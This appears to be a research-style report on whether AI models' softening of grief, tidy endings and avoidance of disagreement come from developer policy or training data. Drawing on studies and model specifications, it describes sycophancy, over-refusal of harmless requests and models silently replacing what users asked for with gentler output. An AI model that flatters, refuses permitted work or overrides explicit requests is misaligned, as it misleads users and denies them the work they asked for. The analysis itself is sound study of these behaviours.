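# Why AI models avoid pain, ambiguity and conflict: deliberate design or training data

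## The question, and how a language model acquires its habits

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time by estimating what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants that run on such models, and people use them to answer questions, talk through personal trouble and write fiction. In all of these uses, readers keep noticing that the assistants soften suffering, treat open questions as settled and make quarrels mild. Some of this is company policy. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to decline certain requests, and they publish documents on how the models should behave. Some of it may instead come from the text and human judgements used in training, without anyone having chosen it. These two causes are hard to tell apart from the outside because either could produce the same text.

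### Pain, ambiguity and conflict

Pain here means grief, injury and trauma, which models tend to soften or leave for something easier. For example, a story about a grieving character may end with the narrator explaining what she has learned. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) found that kind of ending typical of machine fiction. The study took 10,272 human short stories, derived a writing prompt from each, and had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, write stories from the same prompts. About 47% of the models' stories resolved through inner understanding or acceptance, compared with 27% of the human ones. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models, also labelled the stories, and it agreed well with human readers on a sample of 240 labels. Gemini's stories had the bleakest settings of the five models and also the tidiest endings, so the softening affects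 how pain is resolved more than whether it appears.

Models avoid two largely unrelated kinds of ambiguity. In fiction, they resolve endings that could have stayed open, for example by repairing a marriage that the story had left in doubt. In question answering, they treat a question with several readings as if it had one. "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions, but a typical reply names only one actress. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Between 80% and 95% of the responses were plain answers that didn't ask for clarification. Even the Claude models, which were the most likely to ask, did so for about 5% of ambiguous questions at most. Yet when asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. Many also called clear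 questions ambiguous, which makes that gap somewhat less impressive. The newest models tested were from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation, so the rates are out of date, but the distinction between detecting an ambiguity and acting on it is still useful.

Conflict is the loosest of the three terms. In stories, avoiding conflict means weak antagonists and low stakes. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites a study by Rettberg and Wigers of 11,800 stories, all from one model and one prompt, in which the protagonist typically lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition. In conversation, avoiding conflict means reluctance to disagree with the user, as when someone submits a business plan that loses money on every sale and gets praise for its ambition. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense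 of accuracy or candour. In politics, it means keeping a distance, as when a user asks which party has the better tax plan and gets a list of considerations. There is no reason to assume these behaviours share one cause. A company could easily want its model to stay out of elections, but it is hard to imagine one that wants bad business plans praised.

### Refusing a request and answering it blandly

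A model refuses when it declines the task. It answers blandly when it accepts the task but produces something softer, tidier or vaguer than the user asked for. People often call both "censored", but the distinction is important for finding causes. In the experiment by Russell and colleagues, the five models refused 24 stories and wrote 51,336. Almost all the differences between the machine and human stories therefore appeared in stories the models agreed to write, and counting refusals would not have detected them.

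Models also refuse some harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of "Where can I shoot a good photo?", which a model may refuse only because it shares a verb with "How do I shoot someone?"

Some responses fall between answering and refusing. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses the term "soft refusal" for a response that offers suggestions or advice instead of a direct refusal. For example, a user who asks for an angry eulogy might receive advice on coping with loss. OpenAI has since made some of these in-between responses a training goal. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how the company trained GPT-5 to choose among a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays at a high level and leaves out risky detail, and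 a refusal that points to alternatives. Outside researchers can therefore no longer conclude from a falling refusal rate that restrictions have loosened, because partial answers may have replaced the refusals.

### The stages of training

Where a habit comes from depends on when the model could have picked it up. Most commercial developers say little about their training, so the clearest example is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and intermediate versions of the models from every stage of training.

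The first and largest stage is pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 went through about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, academic documents and other text. For each token the training procedure computes a loss,

−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next, and then adjusts the model to make the loss smaller. Nothing in the formula favours kindness or tidy endings. The model gets better by matching whatever the text contains, massacres and greeting cards alike.

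A model that has been through only this stage is a base model. It continues text and has no settled habit of following requests. But the base version of Olmo 3 has already seen some text that resembles an assistant at work. After the main run, the Olmo team trained it on a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. A last stretch of training used long documents.

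Everything after that is post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. The loss can be the same as before, but computed only on the answer's tokens. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) documents a run of the older OLMo 2 1B that worked this way. People or other models write the example answers, so if those writers tend to end with a consoling line, the model is trained to do the same.

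The model is next trained on preference data, which records which of two or more answers a person or a model judged better. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, Lambert describes the usual set-up. A labeller reads two responses and marks a preference on a scale of perhaps five or eight points, which the developer typically reduces to a win or loss. He adds that the winning answer need not be good, only preferred to the alternative. For example, if both candidate stories end in reconciliation, the labeller cannot choose a story that ends differently.

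Developers can use these records to train a reward model, a separate model that learns to score answers as the labellers would, and then use its scores to guide further training. Alternatively, they can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of winning answers relative to losing ones without a separate reward model. Olmo 3 uses DPO. With either method, the model can learn preferences that nobody wrote into the labelling instructions. Lambert counts sycophancy among them because labellers, like other people, enjoy flattery and reward it, and the criteria developers give them often don't mention it.

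The last stage in the Olmo sequence is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model produces answers, a program checks them, and training reinforces the ones that pass. A program can check a sum, or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, but not whether a deathbed scene is well written. This stage may still affect the model's fiction, because its habits share the same parameters and training on one task can change how it handles another. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team also extended this stage to general chat, where no exact check exists.

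According to Ettinger and colleagues, the base stages of the 32B model took about 47 days and the post-training of its first reasoning version took about nine. These durations don't measure how much each stage influenced the model, as the lighthouse stories below show.

### Intention and stage are separate questions

An AI model's avoidance of pain, ambiguity and conflict can be both deliberate and a result of its training data, so whether anyone intended the pattern is a separate question from the stage at which it entered. For example, a company that deletes violent pages before pretraining is deliberately shaping the model through its data. A labeller who prefers happy endings shapes the model later, during post-training, and may have had no instructions about endings.

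Intention comes in degrees, so this report counts a pattern as intended if the developer was aiming at that behaviour in that kind of case. By this definition, over-refusal is unintended, even though the refusal training that causes it was deliberate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a published target for behaviour helps people tell whether something is "a bug or a feature". It also concedes that training can teach things inadvertently and cannot cover every situation, and that a model can apply a lesson to new situations in ways its developer didn't mean. When a model's behaviour differs from the document, OpenAI says it may adjust either one. Accidental behaviour can therefore become policy later, so a rule in today's document is weak evidence about why the behaviour first appeared.

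Crossing the two questions gives four combinations.

**Intended filtering of pretraining text.** To build SafeLM, a small research model, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmfulness, filtered the text, and had a model rewrite much of the harmful material, as described in *Safety Pretraining*. One original page was a bare catalogue entry for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains gently that it shows "a very painful part of our history". The rewrite keeps some of the facts but completely changes the tone. A model trained on 100 billion tokens of such rewriting could plausibly learn to write about violence as a patient parent would.

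In **intended refusal training**, the developer uses post-training to teach the model to decline or hold back. The safe-completion method scores each answer for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both between 0 and 1, and uses h × s as the reward. A full answer that seriously breaks the policy earns zero however helpful it is, so a cautious partial answer can easily score higher.

**Unintended gaps in what people write.** Perhaps nobody removed anything from the training data, but people publish few stories in which a death teaches nothing, so a model that matches the data would rarely write one. For conflict, this explanation looks doubtful. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Narrative Flattening* that the base Olmo 3 model wrote more conflict into continuations of *New Yorker* stories than the human authors had.

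**Unintended effects of post-training.** In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story 20,000 times in all, with no further guidance. At least one of just 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Presumably no company intended this. The words are rare in published novels and in Olmo 3's pretraining text, and only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data contain any of them. They are more common in the stories used for DPO (8.0%) and reinforcement learning (10.9%) than in those used for SFT (3.0%). Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training pushed the models toward the safest stories, away from copyrighted characters and adult content, but they leave the cause open.

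The lighthouse case also makes it harder to say at which stage a habit "enters" a model. The lighthouse came from pretraining, as nearly everything does, and something later made it the most frequent choice. For most of the patterns here, it is more useful to ask at which stage their frequency changed.

### One request, four explanations

Suppose a user asks for a short story in which a woman's father dies before they settle an old quarrel, and asks for the ending to stay unresolved. The story could end with her clearing his flat, finding nothing addressed to her, and locking the door. In a typical AI-written version, she finds a letter in a drawer and forgives him. The request involves pain (the death), ambiguity (the open ending) and conflict (the quarrel). The user has also explicitly asked for an unresolved ending. OpenAI says users can override defaults, so if avoiding these things is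 only a default, the model should follow the request.

A base model may respond to a request by writing more requests, so researchers usually test it differently, by giving it the opening of a story to continue. Li and colleagues did this, and they warn that their comparison of the base model with the SFT version therefore mixes the effect of training with that of a different prompt. One story can't establish a pattern, so the predictions below are about what would be common across many samples.

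| Explanation | Base model, given the opening | Finished model, given the request | Change in training that would alter the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended filtering of pretraining text | Gentle, explanatory death scenes; raw ones scarce | Much the same gentleness | Pretrain again with the original pages left in |
| Intended refusal training | Raw and unresolved versions turn up regularly | Declines, offers advice on grief, or writes around the death | Remove or narrow the refusal examples and rewards |
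| Unintended gaps in what people write | Often the letter in the drawer | The letter in the drawer | Add many stories with open endings to pretraining |
| Unintended effects of post-training | Unresolved endings turn up regularly, among much else | Accepts the request, then supplies the letter | Change the SFT answers or the preference data |

Comparing a base model with its finished version can show whether a habit came from pretraining or post-training, but not whether the developer intended it. Filtering and natural gaps in the pretraining text would leave nearly the same traces in both models, so separating them requires the developer's records or a second model trained with the deleted pages restored. Work on small models gives some support to the prediction that filtering would affect the base model. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that adding safety reflections to pretraining text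 cut the rate at which a base model completed harmful prompts from 9.89% to 2.92%, before any fine-tuning. However, completing harmful prompts is very different from avoiding pain, ambiguity or conflict.

Refusal training, often the first explanation people suggest, is a weak one for this story because the policy categories that Yuan and colleagues name include illicit wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private data, and a father's death is none of these. Caution learned on dangerous requests could still have spread to sad ones, but under the definition above that would be an unintended effect of post-training. Training the same model again without the refusal examples would test this. If the letter still appeared, the example answers and the preference data would be the next explanations to test.

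Both explanations can also be true. A base model might produce the letter slightly more often because readers like letters, and preference training might turn that tendency into a rule. Altering either stage would then partly change the result, and an experimenter who altered only one could mistake it for the sole cause.

Experiments of this kind are much cheaper for post-training than for pretraining. Many laboratories can repeat a stage that takes days, but not the whole run, which Ettinger and colleagues estimate at $2.75 million for the 32B Olmo 3. SafeLM has only 1.7 billion parameters, and its failures can be odd. *Beyond Safe Data* records that it refused to describe a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style because the style was "not appropriate". A larger model trained on the same filtered text might not make that mistake, but it is hard to know without the expensive run.

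## What developers say they intended

Developers have written publicly about how their models should behave. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a long description of intended behaviour, in May 2024 and issued the latest revision on 29 October 2026. Anthropic published a counterpart for its Claude models, called a constitution, in January 2026. Some avoidance is plainly deliberate. For instance, OpenAI restricts erotica and wants its models to stay neutral in politics by default. On flattery and unclear questions, however, OpenAI asks for the opposite of what its models tend to do. None of the rules described below calls for a model to console the characters in a story.

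How much this proves depends on whether training followed the documents, which is harder to establish than what the documents contain.

### Hard rules and defaults

The Model Spec contains both absolute rules and defaults that users can change. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) gave each instruction one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user or guideline. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one at the higher level. OpenAI calls the root and system levels hard rules because neither users nor the companies that build products on its models can override them. These rules mostly prohibit actions such as helping someone make a bomb.

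Defaults rank below the hard rules. A user-level default, such as objectivity, applies until someone explicitly asks for something else. Context alone can override a guideline, such as one on tone. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. In its March 2026 essay on the Spec, OpenAI says the model should generally comply when a user asks for a roast, because the request has more authority than the default against abuse.

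The Spec treats tone and style only as guidelines, which users can override. If a user wants a story's ending left unresolved and the model adds a forgiving letter, the model is departing from the Spec, whatever the cause.

OpenAI built some caution into the highest-ranked rules. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. System rules can also vary with the product and the user's age, so a model may refuse a request in ChatGPT but not in another company's software.

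### Erotica, gore and other difficult subjects

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024, in *Introducing the Model Spec*, and a more permissive revision in February 2025. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the revision, includes the principle that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* described the revision as a move away from extreme caution on sensitive topics.

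That principle covers only ideas and their discussion, and the same announcement still rules out detailed bomb-making instructions and violations of privacy. But OpenAI also said that the Spec's chapter on refusals, "Stay in bounds", covered all the reasons it wanted its models to refuse. If so, a refusal that fits none of those reasons was a mistake by the company's own standard. The October 2025 edition weakens this inference a little, because OpenAI warns there that the public text may not include every detail of its policy. The inference also applies only to refusals, so it doesn't show whether bland answers were mistakes.

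OpenAI also counts unrequested moralising as an error. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the Spec if it first makes the user work through a list of ethical questions. The same presumably applies to a model that begins a murder scene with remarks on the harm violence does.

Sexual and gory material gets stricter treatment. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 text, OpenAI divided problem content into prohibited, restricted and sensitive classes and put erotica and gore in the sensitive one. The gore rule is the closest these documents come to a deliberate limit on pain in fiction. It could well make a battle scene less bloody, but it has no obvious effect on whether a story about a widow ends with her accepting her loss.

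OpenAI's plans for adult content have changed several times. In February 2025 The Decoder reported plans for a "grown-up mode". That October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica. The launch was planned for the first quarter of 2026, according to Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. In mid-March Tech Times' *OpenAI Will Launch a 'Naughty' Version of ChatGPT for Adults Despite Oppositions* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the mode would produce only text, with no erotic images, audio or video. OpenAI's advisers had warned that users might become emotionally dependent on it and that minors might get access.

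Later that month OpenAI put the mode on indefinite hold. Thubron links the decision to the company's turn toward business products and mentions that investors had also been worried. According to the latest report, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), published in September, the project had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

Erotica is the clearest case of deliberate avoidance, because OpenAI publicly weighed whether to allow it for more than a year and kept the restriction. Its motives were not necessarily moral, since one of the three goals that open the October 2025 Spec is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. None of these reports describes a similar debate about sad endings.

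OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the principles require the model to refuse to take part in sexualised or violent immersive roleplay with a teenager. If a fifteen-year-old's horror game keeps stalling, this policy is probably the reason.

### Replies to people in distress

OpenAI also designed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. In October 2025 it updated GPT-5 Instant, the version of GPT-5 that answers without extended reasoning, to detect signs of mental and emotional distress more accurately. OpenAI said mental health experts guided the changes. It wanted the model to calm these conversations and direct people to crisis services where appropriate, in language that feels "supportive and grounding".

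The update also changed which model replied. OpenAI had been using a router, a program that chooses among models, to send sensitive parts of conversations to models that reason at length before replying. It now judged GPT-5 Instant as good as those models at handling such questions, and began sending it conversations in which users showed distress, even if they had selected another non-reasoning model. A researcher who compared models through the ChatGPT app at that time could have attributed one model's gentle replies to another.

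Later that month OpenAI extended the Spec's section on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania. The model should acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing baseless beliefs. A new section, "Respect real-world ties", discourages language that could deepen isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI placed it at root level, so users can't override it by asking for a more devoted companion.

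The intended reply to a man who writes that he can't face another day is therefore gentle and steadying. A novelist who asks for the thoughts of a character in the same state may type almost the same sentences. If she gets the same kind of reply, that is unintended. OpenAI's note on the update gives no figure for how often this happens.

The February 2025 Spec's more general default, a warm, empathetic and helpful conversational style, could have a similar effect. A model trained on thousands of warm replies might not distinguish warmth toward a user from warmth toward a character. OpenAI has since dropped most of this detailed style guidance because it wants style to adapt to each user's language, culture and preferences, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the October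 2026 edition, which OpenAI reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found that OpenAI had also removed the sections "Love humanity" and "Be curious". He thinks this was a mistake because he doesn't consider loving humanity a matter of style. If future models console their characters just as often without the old style guidance, that guidance becomes a less likely explanation, though a company changes many other things between two models.

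### Ambiguous requests and uncertain answers

OpenAI has consistently favoured openness about ambiguity in its published guidance. In February 2025 the company wanted its models to clarify assumptions and uncertain details. In the October 2025 edition, it recommended asking clarifying questions where appropriate and listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from mistakes. In August 2026 it added guidance on questions that rest on false or unsupported premises, and a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

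The newest edition is more specific. According to thezvi, it says the model should try to cover every reading of an ambiguous request and seek clarification as needed. Infobae describes an example in which a user wants help comparing job offers. The model may use something the user said earlier, such as a wish for predictable hours, but it should make that assumption clear so the user can correct it.

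By these standards, a reply to "Who played Annie?" should not just name one actress, but should mention the other films or ask which one the user means. The models in Su and Cardie's tests almost never asked clarifying questions, which is therefore hard to attribute to policy, at least at OpenAI. The comparison is limited because some of those models may have predated the relevant rules.

OpenAI has also pushed in the other direction. When it updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it advertised fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" and credited user feedback for the change. OpenAI evidently wanted less hedging and less overconfidence at once, which is difficult to teach. A caveat is often the only sign that a question has more than one answer, and a model that learns to drop the pointless caveats users reasonably dislike may drop some useful ones too. The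 model could then end up too definite without anyone having wanted it.

All of this concerns ambiguity about what the user means or what the facts are. An open ending in a story is a different kind of ambiguity, which guidance on clarifying questions neither encourages nor discourages.

### Flattery, anger and politics

OpenAI's rules on conflict differ sharply by type of conflict. Its written guidance has opposed flattery since at least February 2025, when, according to The Decoder, the company wanted its models to act like a firm sounding board that doesn't hand out praise. The Model Spec also calls for warmth, and OpenAI addressed this tension in a March 2026 essay. The model should be polite but shouldn't tell white lies that amount to sycophancy and work against the user's interests. For example, praising a business plan that loses money on every sale would break this rule.

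The flattery has nonetheless persisted. *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a page on Releasebot, a site that copies companies' announcements, records an update meant to make GPT-6 less flattering for free users. It is dated 29 October 2026, twenty months after OpenAI began publicly asking for candour.

In the October 2026 edition, OpenAI considers a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as the user's decision. So if someone asks for a furious letter to a landlord, the model may add a word of warning, but it shouldn't quietly write a courteous one instead.

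OpenAI does intend its models to avoid taking political sides. The October 2026 Spec includes an example in which a user who has called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision limiting deference to government agencies. The good answer explains the decision and gives the arguments of both supporters and critics, while the bad one slants the news toward his party without telling him. Infobae reports that OpenAI kept objectivity as one of its firmer defaults when it removed the style guidance. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't choose one by guessing what they would like to hear.

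So when a user asks which party has the better tax plan, a list of considerations is roughly what OpenAI wants the model to give. A user who asks for a fierce speech in favour of one plan should get it, and the neutrality rule doesn't justify toning it down.

Thezvi argues that many of the new edition's examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what OpenAI wants in hard cases. Hardly anyone would defend secretly slanting the news for a Democrat. An easy example about court reporting doesn't show what OpenAI wants from a story whose villain has the better argument.

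### Why models depart from the Model Spec

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully match the Spec, and in March 2026 it gave four reasons. Each would produce somewhat different evidence, so they can be checked against the patterns in this report.

The simplest explanation is delay. OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead, so its newest rules may not have reached its newest model. Delay can't explain twenty months of flattery, but it matters more for the October 2026 edition. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models do not yet fully reflect that edition. Delay also affects which edition a researcher should use. For example, GPT-5.4, one of the models in the story experiment by Russell and colleagues, came out in March 2026, when the December 2025 edition was current.

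Training can also accidentally teach a model behavior that is inconsistent with the Model Spec, which OpenAI says it treats as a serious bug. Flattery fits this explanation well, and a well-known example is the overly agreeable GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

Training also doesn't cover every case, and some unusual requests only appear once millions of people are using a model. Such gaps could explain a strange response to a request for a eulogy that insults the dead. They don't explain the lighthouse stories well, because asking for a story without further instructions is a very ordinary creative request.

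The remaining reason is unintended generalization, in which a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Suppose a developer rewards calm replies to suicidal users, hoping the model will learn to be calm with people in danger. The model could instead learn to be calm whenever a text mentions death. It would earn the same reward in training either way, and the difference would appear only when somebody asked for a tragedy. Of the four reasons, this seems the most promising explanation for softened fiction, but OpenAI doesn't apply it to fiction, and confirming it would take an experiment.

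OpenAI measures the overall gap but gives no estimate of how much each reason contributes to it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented test scenarios for checking how well models follow the Model Spec, and OpenAI reports that newer models do better. A small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules written after them. The tests use a small number of representative examples to cover as much of the Spec as possible. This is a sensible way to catch a model that lies or flatters, but it would probably miss one that ends too many of its stories in acceptance, because each story looks fine on its own.

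### Whether training followed the documents

A published rule shows what a company wants, or at least what it wants people to think it wants, but it doesn't show what caused a model's behaviour, even when the behaviour matches the rule. OpenAI's Model Spec once advised models to show their work before answering hard problems that required calculation. Newer models do this without the advice because they learn it during reinforcement learning. Someone who had only the old Spec and a new model would wrongly conclude that the rule caused the behaviour.

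A broken public rule also doesn't prove that the behavior was an accident. Suppose a model praises the bad business plan although the Spec forbids it. Perhaps OpenAI trained the model to be candid but other training outweighed that, in which case the flattery is an accident. Perhaps the rule played little part in the model's training, and the mismatch shows only that the Spec describes what OpenAI hoped for. Or perhaps an unpublished instruction asked for encouragement, and the flattery was intended. The public rule would be the same in each case, so it can't settle which explanation is right.

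It therefore matters how closely each company ties its document to training. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it was training its models to align with the Spec's principles. But it also describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people, and the Spec leaves out the training recipes. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it was exploring new methods to get models to absorb the principles, which suggests that the existing methods had shortcomings.

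The link is better documented for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that the constitution is a crucial part of training, but that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) says the company uses it to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. Willison (2026) describes evidence from outside the company. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its own values. The text wasn't in the system prompt, the instructions a company places before each conversation, so the model had apparently absorbed it in training. Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that it had been used in training, and the company released the full constitution in January 2026.

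The episode makes it much harder to dismiss the constitution as public relations, though a model that can recite a document doesn't necessarily behave as it recommends. If Claude consistently did something the constitution clearly discouraged, a lack of training on the document would be a weak explanation.

Clear discouragement may be harder to find. Thezvi contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Azar likewise describes a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, alongside a few hard constraints such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. It is fairly easy to check whether a model inferred a political slant that nobody asked for, but whether a tidy ending is out of character for Claude is a matter of interpretation. Askell and Carlsmith also credit several Claude models among the contributors to *Claude's constitution*,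 so the text may contain some preferences those models acquired in earlier training.

Some behaviour that users notice comes from a system prompt rather than from training. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational through what its release notes call a "personality system prompt update". Such a change is deliberate, takes effect without retraining, and can disappear when someone uses the same model outside ChatGPT. A soft tone may therefore come from the prompt rather than from refusal training or internet text, so the prompt is worth checking first.

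### Instructions to the people who rate answers

The instructions companies give labellers would settle the most about what developers intended, because labellers need guidance on what makes one eulogy or short story better than another, but companies tend to keep these instructions private. Lambert's observation that the criteria often fail to mention flattery is useful, but it describes general practice, not what a particular company told its labellers about fiction.

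Anthropic uses its constitution to rank responses, so part of its standard is public, but this doesn't show what more specific guidance accompanies the constitution when two short stories are compared. OpenAI has disclosed more about outsiders' opinions than about its labellers' instructions. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some rules where they didn't and released the data. Those people were judging behaviour against the rules, so their answers don't show how labellers chose between two stories during training.

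OpenAI says its public Spec is fully consistent with the behaviour it intends, even where it omits details. If that is right, no private guideline should tell labellers to reward flattery. But a guideline that told them to prefer stories with a satisfying resolution would contradict very little in the Spec, as long as the model still obeyed users who asked for something else. If such a guideline exists, the model's neat endings are deliberate. If the guidelines don't mention endings, the neat endings may come from the labellers' own taste. The published documents don't show which is the case.

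## What pretraining text contains, and what changes when it is filtered

The cause may also come before labellers make any choices. According to the gap hypothesis, models avoid what their pretraining text lacks, whether because people seldom write it or because developers deleted it before training.

The hypothesis is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to prefer comfort at any point in training. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 stories about a dead father end in forgiveness. A model that matched this text perfectly would end about 90% of its own stories that way. The share could be higher in practice, because developers often run models at a "temperature" below 1, a setting that favours likely continuations over unlikely ones. If the ending were a single choice between forgiveness, with probability p, and anything else, a temperature T would change the probability of forgiveness to

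p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

At T = 0.5, a 90% share becomes about 99%. This is only a rough approximation, because models choose fragments of text rather than whole endings, but it shows how a mild imbalance in the training text could become nearly total in the output.

The same arithmetic limits what the hypothesis can explain, because a low temperature mainly raises the probability of whatever is already most common. Russell and colleagues found that models' stories resolved through understanding or acceptance much more often than human stories did. A gap could explain the difference if acceptance was the most common single ending in the pretraining text, or if that text was more consoling overall than the human stories in the study, but neither condition is obviously true.

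*The Storyteller in the Model* (Rigby, Saremi and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the hypothesis to how models play villains. It discusses an experiment by Yi and colleagues in which models played virtuous characters well but turned subtle villains into merely aggressive ones. Yi and colleagues mainly blamed safety training. Rigby and colleagues respond that safety training is a product of human text, in which stories about helpful people dominate. This is hard to test, since almost anything developers do to a model has some source in human writing. The paper is a literature review with no new data, and Rigby and colleagues acknowledge that post-training changes models so much that it is hard to trace a habit back to the pretraining text.

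A more testable version predicts that the missing material is scarce in the corpus, that base models already avoid it, and that models would produce it if it were restored to the corpus. Li and colleagues' comparison is evidence against the prediction about base models in the case of conflict, because the base Olmo 3 wrote more conflict than human authors did.

### What people write down

In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and Desu (2014) used human ratings of 100,000 words from 24 bodies of text in 10 languages. They found that the words generally leaned positive, largely regardless of how often people used them. This supports what Boucher and Osgood called the Pollyanna hypothesis in 1969.

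But these are ratings of individual words, and a story can be bleak without bleak words. "She laid two places for dinner, then put one back" contains no word that a rater would mark as sad. The language human novelists use also leans positive, so that lean can't by itself explain why models write more consoling stories than people do from the same prompts.

Stories are harder to measure than words. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) studied Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens that includes web pages, news, books and social media. They extracted about 51 million three-sentence passages and selected about 13 million of them. They used small classifiers, trained on labels from a larger model, Gemma, to rate features such as conflict, emotion and change in a character's condition. The classifiers' agreement with human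 ratings on character and setting features averaged 0.68, where 1 would be perfect.

Narrative features were very unevenly distributed across sources, topics and formats. A developer who gives less weight to books or Reddit could therefore unintentionally reduce a model's exposure to stories. Johnson and colleagues suggest that such choices, and not only preference training, may partly explain why machine fiction is weak.

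Their data can't show how much of Dolma is fiction, because they chose three quarters of the passages from those a classifier had scored as narrative. It also can't show how stories end, because three sentences can reveal a quarrel but are usually too few to show whether the people make up.

*Organize the Web* (2025) sorts a web corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and format, and examines how the mixture changes after quality filtering. These labels could help estimate how much personal writing a corpus contains. They would be less useful for tone, since a bleak cancer memoir and an uplifting one could easily receive the same labels. The gap hypothesis depends on the amount of fiction and first-person testimony in open corpora, which is still poorly known.

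There is better evidence that older corpora, at least, contained harsh text in general. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found non-negligible amounts of toxic and abusive content in pretraining text, and models of that time could produce toxic language without a toxic prompt. This doesn't settle much about whether the corpora also contained grief or well-written antagonists, because forum insults involve plenty of conflict but very few characters.

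### How filters decide what to delete

Developers don't train on everything they collect. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight approaches to keeping harmful material out of pretraining text. Blocklists and classifiers are the most relevant here because they delete text from the corpus.

A blocklist is a list of forbidden words. A program discards any sentence or page that contains one of them. This takes little enough computation to run on billions of pages, but the program matches words without regard to meaning. If the list contains "rape", the program discards a survivor's account along with the pornography that the developer wanted to remove. It also keeps a cruel page that contains none of the listed words.

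A quality classifier scores web pages by how closely they resemble a collection of text that seems trustworthy. The developer picks this collection, such as Wikipedia, published books, or pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, and trains a small model to distinguish it from ordinary web pages. The model then estimates the probability that each new page belongs to the trusted collection, and the developer keeps only pages that score above some threshold. This can remove harmless pages. For example, a mother's unpunctuated forum post about her stillborn son may score too low because it doesn't read like an encyclopedia.

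Toxicity classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled as abusive or harmless, and developers discard pages that the classifiers give high scores. These classifiers can use context better than a word list can. Their mistakes depend on what the labellers considered toxic and on whether the examples included people describing abuse they had suffered.

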